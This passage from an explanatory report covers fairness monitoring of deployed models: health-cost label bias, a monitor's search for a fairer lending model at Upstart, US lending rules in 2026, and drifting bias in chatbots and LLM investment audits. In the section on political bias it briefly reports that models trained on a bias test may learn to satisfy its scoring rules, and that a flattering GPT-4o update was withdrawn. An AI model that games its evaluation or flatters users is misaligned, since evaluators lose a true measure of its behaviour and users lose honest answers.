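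Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

More data would not have helped, because the algorithm was already good at predicting costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so a monitor that compared predictions with costs would have found no problem. The researchers found the bias only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a measure of health separate from the label.

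The paper's best-known figure, the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those selected, comes from a simulation, not from a new model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance, so 46.5% is better understood as a measure of the problem than as a forecast of what a correction would achieve.

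Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label by training three models in the same way, each on a different outcome. One outcome was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
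|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on illness was better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

Human review did much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

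The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the paper mentions only a hope of including such improvements in a future version.

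It is unclear whether that version ever reached hospitals. Two US senators wrote to major insurers after the study, but Obermeyer (2024) said in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use. He urged public health programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict, so that nobody could sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of need. Buyers could ask for this statement now, without access to the model's internals.

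### Restricting or withdrawing a model

If a model works for some people and fails for others, the quickest protection may be to stop using it where it fails. For example, limiting Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model to its original patients would have kept the number of people screened per true case near its old level. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that the heavier workload in the broader population might still be acceptable, so the decision depends on the costs and benefits of screening.

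Restricting a model's use can hurt the group the restriction is meant to protect. If a hospital stops scoring women because its model misses too many of their complications, and offers no substitute, women lose the calls the model did prompt. The hospital could instead offer a call to every woman above a certain age, or have nurses judge each case, and then check whether fewer complications go unnoticed.

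Customers of commercial models may be unable to update them. According to Davis, Walsh and Matheny, licences can forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a model, and poor documentation can make an update difficult even when the licence permits it. The hospital must then wait for the vendor to update the model, or restrict or stop its use. Davis and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed guidance on when fairness drift justifies a pause. A buyer could address both problems in the contract by securing the right to recalibrate and specifying how large the gap must be before it may suspend the model without penalty.

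Whatever replaces the model needs the same monitoring, even if, as in Amsterdam, the replacement is human caseworkers.

### Checking whether the gap really narrowed

Comparing the gap before and after an update may not show the update's effect, because the population may have changed too. The gap could have narrowed without the update, or the update could have prevented it from getting worse. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines a better comparison, in which the team keeps a copy of the original model running in the background and scores the same new cases with both versions. The team subtracts the original model's gap from the updated model's gap in each period and averages the differences. Neither version may have learned from these cases, and the team must not have used them to decide on an update.

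This comparison can still mislead, because audits usually report the size of a gap and ignore its direction. Chance then makes a gap of zero look larger than zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance alone will make an audit measure an average gap of about 2 points in the original model. The update then seems to have widened the gap by only 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't correct this error.

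The choice of statistical method also matters a great deal. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period, and calculated the margin of error in two standard ways from the same data. An audit counted as conclusive if it could show that the gap had grown or shrunk by more than half a percentage point, or that it had changed by less than that. With the more cautious method, only 81 audits were conclusive, and three of those were wrong. With the other, 419 were conclusive, but 43 were wrong, including 13 that showed the gap shrinking when it had not. An organisation that tried both methods and reported the clearer result would be choosing the less reliable one. It should fix the method, and the smallest change it cares about, before it sees the data.

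With 12,500 people per audit, the cautious method was inconclusive 96% of the time. Many organisations will therefore be unable to show that an update slightly changed a gap. They can still rule out a large change and report how each group fared.

Ceross and Zhu's analysis of US census records shows why those separate figures matter. The models predicted employment in 29 states and were updated at fixed intervals. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but it raised the rate for Black people by 0.56 points compared with keeping the original model. The researchers also analyzed the same predictions and updates with each record weighted by the number of people it represented. In that calculation, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points and raised the rate for Black people by 1.06 points.

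## How much accuracy may a fairer model cost?

Some corrections make a model less accurate, so an organisation has to decide how much accuracy it will give up to narrow a fairness gap. In US lending, the argument is usually about a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap. From 2020 to 2024, an outside monitor looked for one at Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks. The monitor found a promising candidate, but the two never agreed on how accurate such a model had to be.

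The dispute began in February 2020, when an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that lenders such as Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges serving mostly one minority counted, on average, the same as others. In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. The firm examined the changed model and did not test whether the changes had helped.

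### Approvals, prices and proxies

Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. The traditional US test has three steps: determining whether the practice puts the group at a material disadvantage, if so, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether an alternative could serve that need with less harm. The tests in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) follow the same steps.

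For approvals, the monitor used the same ratio as the four-fifths rule but set the limit at 0.90 instead of 0.80. A ratio of 0.85 would pass under the four-fifths rule, but here it was low enough to start a search for an alternative model. The monitor argued that the stricter limit was justified because an automated model is easier to change and retest than a human hiring process.

In early 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Women also fared worse than men, but their ratio was above that limit. A year later, Hispanic applicants had fallen behind too, but Black applicants were still the only group with a ratio below 0.90. The monitor did not publish the ratios and had to estimate race using BISG.

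The approval gap did not show that Upstart had broken the law, because the monitor had not adjusted for differences in creditworthiness. The monitor chose not to because, if a credit score causes the gap, comparing only people with the same score makes the gap disappear. Nobody would then ask whether a different measure could predict repayment equally well and turn away fewer Black applicants.

For prices, the monitor divided the difference in average interest rates by the typical spread of rates, with a limit of 0.30. If one group paid 24% on average, another paid 22% and the spread was 8 points, the result would be 0.25, within the limit. Black, Hispanic and female applicants were offered somewhat worse rates, but none of the gaps exceeded 0.30. In the announcement that closed the monitoring, Upstart (2024) and the two advocacy groups stated that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities",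 although it had found some and judged them too small to pursue.

The pricing and approval gaps are connected because Upstart turns people down when the rate it calculates is above the lender's maximum. A lender with a low maximum will therefore tend to have a smaller pricing gap and a larger approval gap. Relman Colfax ran its test with the rules of one large partner bank, which had the highest maximum rate, so the approval gap may have been wider at banks with lower maximums.

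The third test checked for proxies, variables that help the model only or mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. Upstart's variables did not meaningfully predict race or national origin. In a further report, Relman Colfax (2022) extended the test to sex and age using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of a group's members are identified and fewer other people are mislabelled as members. Adding Upstart's variables raised the score for predicting sex from 0.649 to 0.748, an increase the monitor did not consider substantial. The score for predicting whether someone was 62 or older rose from 0.062 to 0.557.

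A variable that predicts age may still have a legitimate use, so the monitor trained the model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. If these variables helped only by showing which side of 62 a borrower was on, removing them would not change accuracy within either group. Removing them reduced accuracy, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not acting solely as proxies for age. This evidence is limited because graduation year can still distinguish a 25-year-old from a 60-year-old within the younger group. The monitor recommended limiting how far back such variables could reach, and Upstart agreed. The tests covered only individual variables, so they could not rule out that the model had combined several into a proxy.

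### Searching for a fairer model

The monitor looked for an alternative by dropping different combinations of variables, adjusting the model's settings, retraining it and measuring the accuracy and fairness gaps of each version. It used estimated race to compare the finished models, but no model received race as an input.

A version of the model that helps one group can harm another. The monitor would not recommend a model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsened a ratio already below it. In one of its hypothetical examples, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor's rules would allow this, whereas a rule against any deterioration would block the large gain because of a very small loss.

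Accuracy was the harder problem. Upstart measures it with an error score, where lower is better. It divides past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The scores below are invented.

| Part left out | Current model | Fairer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
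| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 10, so it could easily score 490 or 510 on similar loans. The monitor's rule was to accept a fairer model if its average was within one standard error of the current model's, so this one passes with an average of 505.

Upstart's method uses the last column. The fairer model did worse on every part, and the average difference of 5 has a standard error of only about 0.4, so the loss of accuracy is almost certainly real. The two methods give different results because some parts contain borrowers who are hard for both models to predict. Upstart's method removes that shared variation by subtracting one model's score from the other's.

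Upstart's method is better for telling whether the fairer model is less accurate, but it does not show whether a loss of 5 points matters. The monitor argued that Upstart had deployed its current model knowing that it might score 510, so Upstart would struggle to claim that a model expected to score 505 could not meet its needs.

That argument has a weakness, because the standard error depends on how much testing the lender does. For Upstart's real model it was 10 points with five parts, but nearer 5 with the 15 or more test runs Upstart normally uses. More testing would therefore shrink the permitted loss, even though each lost point would cost the business as much as before. Upstart's approach has a similar flaw, since with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. Some lenders avoid both problems by fixing a limit in advance. Relman Colfax gives the example of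 a lender that would not rebuild a model for a 5% decline in accuracy, and so accepts the same decline in exchange for a smaller gap.

### What the alternatives would have cost

The search produced two serious candidates, which the monitor called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
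| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more, to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 2 met the monitor's accuracy rule, even with the narrower limit of 5 points, but Model 4 did not. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its direct income. But its partners would have borne the expected losses and might have taken their money elsewhere.

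The profit figures were calculated as if the current model's predictions were correct, but the monitor knew they were not. The monitor's tests suggested that the model overestimated defaults, and nobody knew how many of the applicants Upstart had refused would have repaid. The real cost could therefore have been smaller. Model 2 was also as good as the current model at identifying people who would default, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting who would repay early. This makes it less likely that using Model 2 would have harmed borrowers through loans they could not repay.

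The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would persist after launch. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative scored 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it scored only 0.4 points worse and did better on two of five parts. But the monitor had used records up to early 2021 to decide which variables to drop, so the alternative benefited from information about the loans used to test it. The monitor interpreted the result with caution.

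Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. In September 2022, Relman Colfax wrote that it would probably have recommended Model 2, but that there was no point in adopting an alternative to a model no longer in use. It recommended instead that Upstart repeat the tests on its current model and at each later update, adopt any fairer version that met the accuracy rule and the other conditions, and report the results.

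The monitor had been appointed 21 months earlier. Safeguards for confidential data had made its work slower than a company's own testing would be. Language models also change too fast for many audits to keep up. A lender that searches for fairer versions during each update avoids this delay because it can compare them with the other candidates before choosing a model.

### The impasse

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024). It improved its testing before each update and adopted the 0.90 limit for approvals, but it rejected the accuracy rule.

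Upstart argued that the rule was statistically unsound and would reduce its models' accuracy unacceptably. A traditional bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart's business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, and on lenders and investors who are very sensitive to errors in estimating credit risk.

The monitor replied that developers tune a model for the best possible error score, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. It knew of no ruling on a comparable case, and under the official commentary on federal lending rules, the test was only whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful practice.

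The estimated 3.6% loss of profit, though imperfect, would have been a better subject for negotiation than either statistical method because it describes what Upstart's partners stood to lose. They could have weighed it against the number of additional Black applicants who would get a loan.

Upstart offered its own alternative, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds them back so that training can reduce them. Upstart said this could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not validate it because the parties had reached an impasse and the monitoring was ending. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use it mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would usually rely on an older search method.

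The final report gives no approval ratios for 2024 and does not identify any fairer model that Upstart put into use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether more than three years of monitoring narrowed the gap for Black applicants.

### US lending rules in late 2026

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for personal loans like Upstart's, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. For these loans, the bureau thus rejects both sides' assumption that federal law could require a lender to adopt a fairer model. The bureau explains in its summary, on the page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation. The test dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group.

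The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike other statutes that allow disparate-impact claims, contains no language about effects, and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes this reasoning. The rule took effect on 21 July, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders still have a legal reason to test for proxies.

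Mortgage lenders have stronger reasons to keep searching for alternatives. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule does not change that law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (May 2026) predicts that the rule will have its largest effects on lending that the Fair Housing Act does not cover, such as unsecured loans, credit cards and most car finance.

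The courts may also reject the CFPB's interpretation. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the changes. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, one of the groups behind the Upstart monitoring (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*), and neither appears to have produced a ruling on the rule's validity.

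State law gives lenders another reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the group claims, among other things, that the rule makes a mortgage lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas under federal law the person suing has to show that one did. If that reading is right, a lender that had never searched would have little evidence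 to offer.

The association also argues that the surest way to comply is to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. This objection applies only partly to a search like the one at Upstart, because the resulting model treats applicants with the same data identically, whatever their race. But the lender would still choose between models partly by their results for racial groups, and a court might object to that. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero wrote in early September.

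A lender that makes only unsecured loans now has much less to fear from the CFPB if it does not search for a fairer model. Searching could even increase its legal risk in some states, because a record that it found a viable fairer model and chose not to use it might help someone suing the lender. The lender may still have a commercial reason to search, since it can make more good loans with a model that wrongly refuses fewer people.

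## How is bias tracked in language models that keep changing?

A lender knows what its model decided about each applicant and eventually learns which borrowers repaid. The developer of a chatbot has much less information. Users ask for anything from a cover letter to a bedtime story, and many of these requests have no single correct answer, so the developer cannot simply count errors. It also seldom knows a user's race, age or disability. It may replace its models every few months, so a measurement can be out of date before anyone has acted on it.

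Developers work around this by comparing a model's answers with each other. A tester sends the model the same request twice, changing one detail about the user, and has a second language model, the grader, look for differences between the answers. Because the tester chooses the detail, nobody needs a record of any real user's group. But the test measures how the model reacts to that detail, not how well it serves the people who share it.

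### Changing the user's name

ChatGPT can pick up a user's name from earlier chats or from saved instructions. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) studies whether the name changes the answers. Researchers took the first message from real chats, attached names associated with different genders and ethnic groups, and generated several answers for each name. A language model compared the answers so that staff did not have to read users' conversations. Human raters separately checked how reliable the model's judgments were.

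In one example, ChatGPT was asked for five simple projects for "ECE" and suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name, but electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's name. OpenAI found that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Of 66 kinds of task, story-writing showed the most bias, because the main character's gender tended to match the one suggested by the user's name.

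ChatGPT's answers vary even when the name stays the same, so this kind of test has to allow for chance. If the grader finds a stereotype in 3% of pairs with different names and in 2% of pairs with the same name, the name accounts for only one of the three percentage points.

Swapping names also misses every other difference between groups' chats. Suppose older users write longer questions, and the model answers long questions badly. Putting a younger person's name on the same long question would produce an equally bad answer, so the test would show no gap even though the model serves older users worse.

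OpenAI now uses a version of the name study to check new models. For the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias on them. In each conversation, a user gives a typically male or female name, then asks for something such as a fairytale. GPT-4o, also an older model, graded the answers. OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its result was within the margin of error of those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI included the test again in its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6.

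Dividing by ten is the weak step. The hard prompts reflect GPT-4o-mini's failings, and a newer model may have different ones. Suppose a new model gives harmfully different answers on 3% of the hard prompts, which OpenAI would report as 0.3%. If the model's rate on ordinary requests is a third of its rate on the hard prompts, the true figure is 1%. OpenAI could check the ratio by measuring both rates again for each new model.

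Published scores are also a poor way to track bias over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the newest ones because the graders, test data and policies change. Someone comparing scores across reports might therefore mistake the effects of a new grader for fairness drift. A developer that still has the old model can avoid this by scoring it side by side with the new one on the same test, as Ceross and Zhu recommend for other kinds of model.

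### Written prompts and real traffic

A chatbot can also treat users differently based on their politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports two separate measurements, one on prompts OpenAI wrote and one on real use.

The written test covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on its level of bias. It looks for five faults:

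- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The models answered angrily liberal questions less neutrally than angrily conservative ones, which is a fairness gap between users with different political views.

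OpenAI also applied the same scoring method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. A rate of 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of political answers if one answer in 100 concerned politics, and 10% if one in 1,000 did. A rate for political conversations alone would be much more useful to people who ask about politics.

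The 30% improvement was measured on the written prompts, so it does not show that users met less bias. OpenAI says it built the test to train its models as well as to check them, so the models may have learned to satisfy the scoring rules in particular. GPT-5 thinking also graded its own answers, among others. OpenAI does not identify the change in training that lowered the scores. The 2024 name study offers somewhat better evidence that training can help, because it found fewer harmful stereotypes after the later stages of training. It does not show that a monitoring result prompted those stages. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in response to complaints, not to a measured gap between groups.

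One way to check a model that grades others for bias is to compare its grades with those of another company's model. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models are even-handed by giving them paired requests from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5 also graded a subsample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A monitor that made the same mistake would miss a chatbot that gave one group of users polite but unhelpful answers. It would help to keep a few hundred answers graded by people and test every new grader on them before trusting its results.

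Measuring gaps between languages and dialects requires a different test. OpenAI began its political test with US English, and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Those signs don't establish that the amount of bias is the same or that answers are equally accurate. A developer could measure accuracy by having native speakers write the same 1,000 factual questions in two dialects. If the model got 8% wrong in one and 14% in the other, the 6-point gap would be more than four times its standard error. Comparing real chats would be harder, because speakers of different dialects may ask about different things.

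### An investment test repeated over 13 months

Organisations that build on a bought model have less control over it than its developer, because the provider can change the model without consulting them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how such changes affect a fairness audit. It imitated a venture capital fund that asks a language model whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

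The 36 names were divided equally between women and men and among six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Each founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the 36 names with the six universities gave 216 different founders. Facchini presented each founder to each model 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

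The first round, in September 2025, covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second came exactly a year later and added models from Anthropic. The third, in October 2026, repeated the original pitch and tested five others. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had removed DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. The table shows its results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average investments divided by the typical spread of the amounts, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. The origin rows compare each group's names with White American names, and the last two rows compare universities abroad with American ones.

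| Effect on the amount invested by GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
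| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university shrank by about a fifth. In money, it fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Nearly all the decline came from the American universities, where the gap between Harvard and Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629. The gap between Oxford and Sussex stayed close to €17,000, and that between Tsinghua and Harbin stayed below €5,000. An audit that reported only the average would not have described any of these three gaps well.

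In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with White American names less, on average, than founders in every other origin group. A year later, French names no longer had an advantage over White American names, and only Roma names still had one that was clearly above zero.

Determining which of these changes were real is harder. The 5,400 calls contain only six names for each origin, so each name accounts for 150 of a group's 900 calls. If the model reacts oddly to one French name, repeating the calls with the same names will not show how it treats French names in general. Facchini therefore ran the tests in two ways. When the tests treated every call as separate evidence, four of the nine changes were significant, including those for elite universities and French names. When the tests allowed for the small number of names, none of the nine was significant on its own after correction for multiple testing.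 A joint test of all nine still found a change in the overall pattern that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005).

The October results help separate lasting change from ordinary variation. The elite advantage moved by 0.10 over the year but only 0.01 over the next five weeks. The effect for women moved about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so there is no good evidence that it drifted. But one repeat gives only a rough idea of how much a model varies from run to run.

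### A changed service and a replaced model

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it runs, for instance by altering a safety filter or default setting. In "product drift", the provider retires the model or puts a different one behind the same name.

Providers sometimes change the system around a model and sometimes replace the model itself. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. In July 2026 Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same underlying model. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change in GPT-4.1 looks like version drift, because both rounds used an identical prompt and requested the same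 dated version of the model, but the answers alone cannot rule out that OpenAI had quietly substituted another model.

Facchini studied product drift by comparing each 2025 model with the one its provider offered a year later. The table shows the advantage of an elite university, as an effect size and in euros.

| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Elite advantage | Model in September 2026 | Elite advantage | October 2026 |
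|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.47 (€16,950) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 (€24,987) | 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 (€32,141) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 (€21,051) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 0.24 (€31,421) | V4 Pro | 0.77 (€75,055) | 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | 0.23 (€24,084) | Large 2512 | 0.51 (€19,691) | 0.57 |
| Anthropic | – | – | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 (€36,709) | 0.88 |

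Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, but the size of the advantage was unpredictable. Whether it grew or shrank can depend on the measure. Mistral's effect size more than doubled while the gap in euros fell, because the new model's investments varied much less from one call to the next. The gap in euros seems more useful to a founder.

Between V3.1 and V4 Pro, DeepSeek's bias in favor of founders from elite universities shrank in the amounts it gave but grew in its choice of whom to fund. Among the founders it funded, V3.1 gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than others, while V4 Pro gave them €9,403 more. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, because V4 Pro funded about 91% of founders from elite universities, up from about 62%, while the rate for others barely changed and stayed below 60%. A fund that monitored only the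 amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

Women received more than men in all 16 runs on the original pitch. The effect ranged from 0.07 for Mistral's older model to 0.54 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it grew in three of the four model replacements. These results may be weak evidence of who would win a competition for limited money. Facchini describes another study in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to rank them first.

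The origin results are the most fragile. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name reversed the direction of at least one origin effect, although all the reversed effects were small (0.10 or less). GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini did not check which gender or origin people would associate with them.

In joint tests, all four replacement models treated founders differently from their predecessors. Only DeepSeek's changes, for elite universities and for women, remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing. Facchini also tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, but the other comparisons mix the effect of a new model with whatever else changed in a year.

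Bias measurements can go out of date quickly. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage nearly doubled, from about €36,700 to about €71,100, although the model name and settings were the same. The change was statistically significant even after accounting for the small number of names tested. Facchini cannot tell whether Anthropic had altered the service or the model varies this much without any alteration.

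### What the providers promise

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the customer will get advance notice of a change. The notice periods below come from the documentation, which a provider can edit at any time.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice given for a model in the study |
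|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January 2027) |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Large 2411) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is documented (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet, since Claude Fable 5.1 remains in service |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and in each the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Some rules accept a single audit for a full year, but no company promises that much notice.

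Even two weeks is long enough to audit a replacement model if the old and new models are both available, since one run of 5,400 calls to Claude took just over an hour. A fund would need more time to agree on what to do about a bad result, which might mean finding another provider.

### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Facchini proposes recording the exact model version with every answer. The study's own 2025 data lack this record, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers comes from the program that requested them. With a version record, a fund could also tell which of its past decisions a given audit covers.

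Recording the model's name would not have caught every change in the study. When Claude's results shifted in October, the name returned with each answer stayed the same. Google announced its redirection in a changelog, but Facchini found no disclosure in the model's responses. To build a complete record, customers therefore need providers to attach a code that changes whenever the model or the way it runs changes.

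The second proposal is to repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. This works well for product drift, which providers announce with a date. It would have prompted new audits of all three models that disappeared. A fund that retested DeepSeek's replacement on both the funding decision and the amount would have found the wider gap in funding rates. But the proposal would not have prompted an audit of GPT-4.1 during the year its pattern changed, because nobody announced a change.

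A fund can cover that gap with small tests at regular intervals. By the usual formula, comparing two rounds of about 1,600 calls each would detect a change of 0.2 in the elite effect four times out of five, if the calls are independent. Detecting a change of 0.1, as in GPT-4.1, takes about four times as many calls. A fund that repeats the test every week would also need a rule such as CUSUM to limit false alarms. It should reuse the exact prompt so that it doesn't mistake the effect of new wording for a change in the model.

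Facchini's third proposal is to audit a whole class of models, on the grounds that some biases persist when one model replaces another. The October round supports this for elite universities. Across six models and six pitches, including an energy-monitoring system and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes, the elite-university advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the advantage varied a great deal even for the other five models, with each model's largest effect across pitches between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest.

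A fund can therefore use an audit of a class to decide what to look for in the next model, but not to certify that the next model's gap will be below a limit. The audit is also weaker evidence of fairness than of bias, because a sixth model could have a gap for Roma names even if the first five showed none. The elite advantage was a favourable example, because Facchini wanted a bias that was large and common to all the models, and developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds.

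An organisation that needs a stable model can download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers. The provider then cannot change or withdraw it, so an audit stays valid for longer. The organisation would have to maintain the system and might give up the performance of newer commercial models. It would still have to watch for changes in the people it serves.

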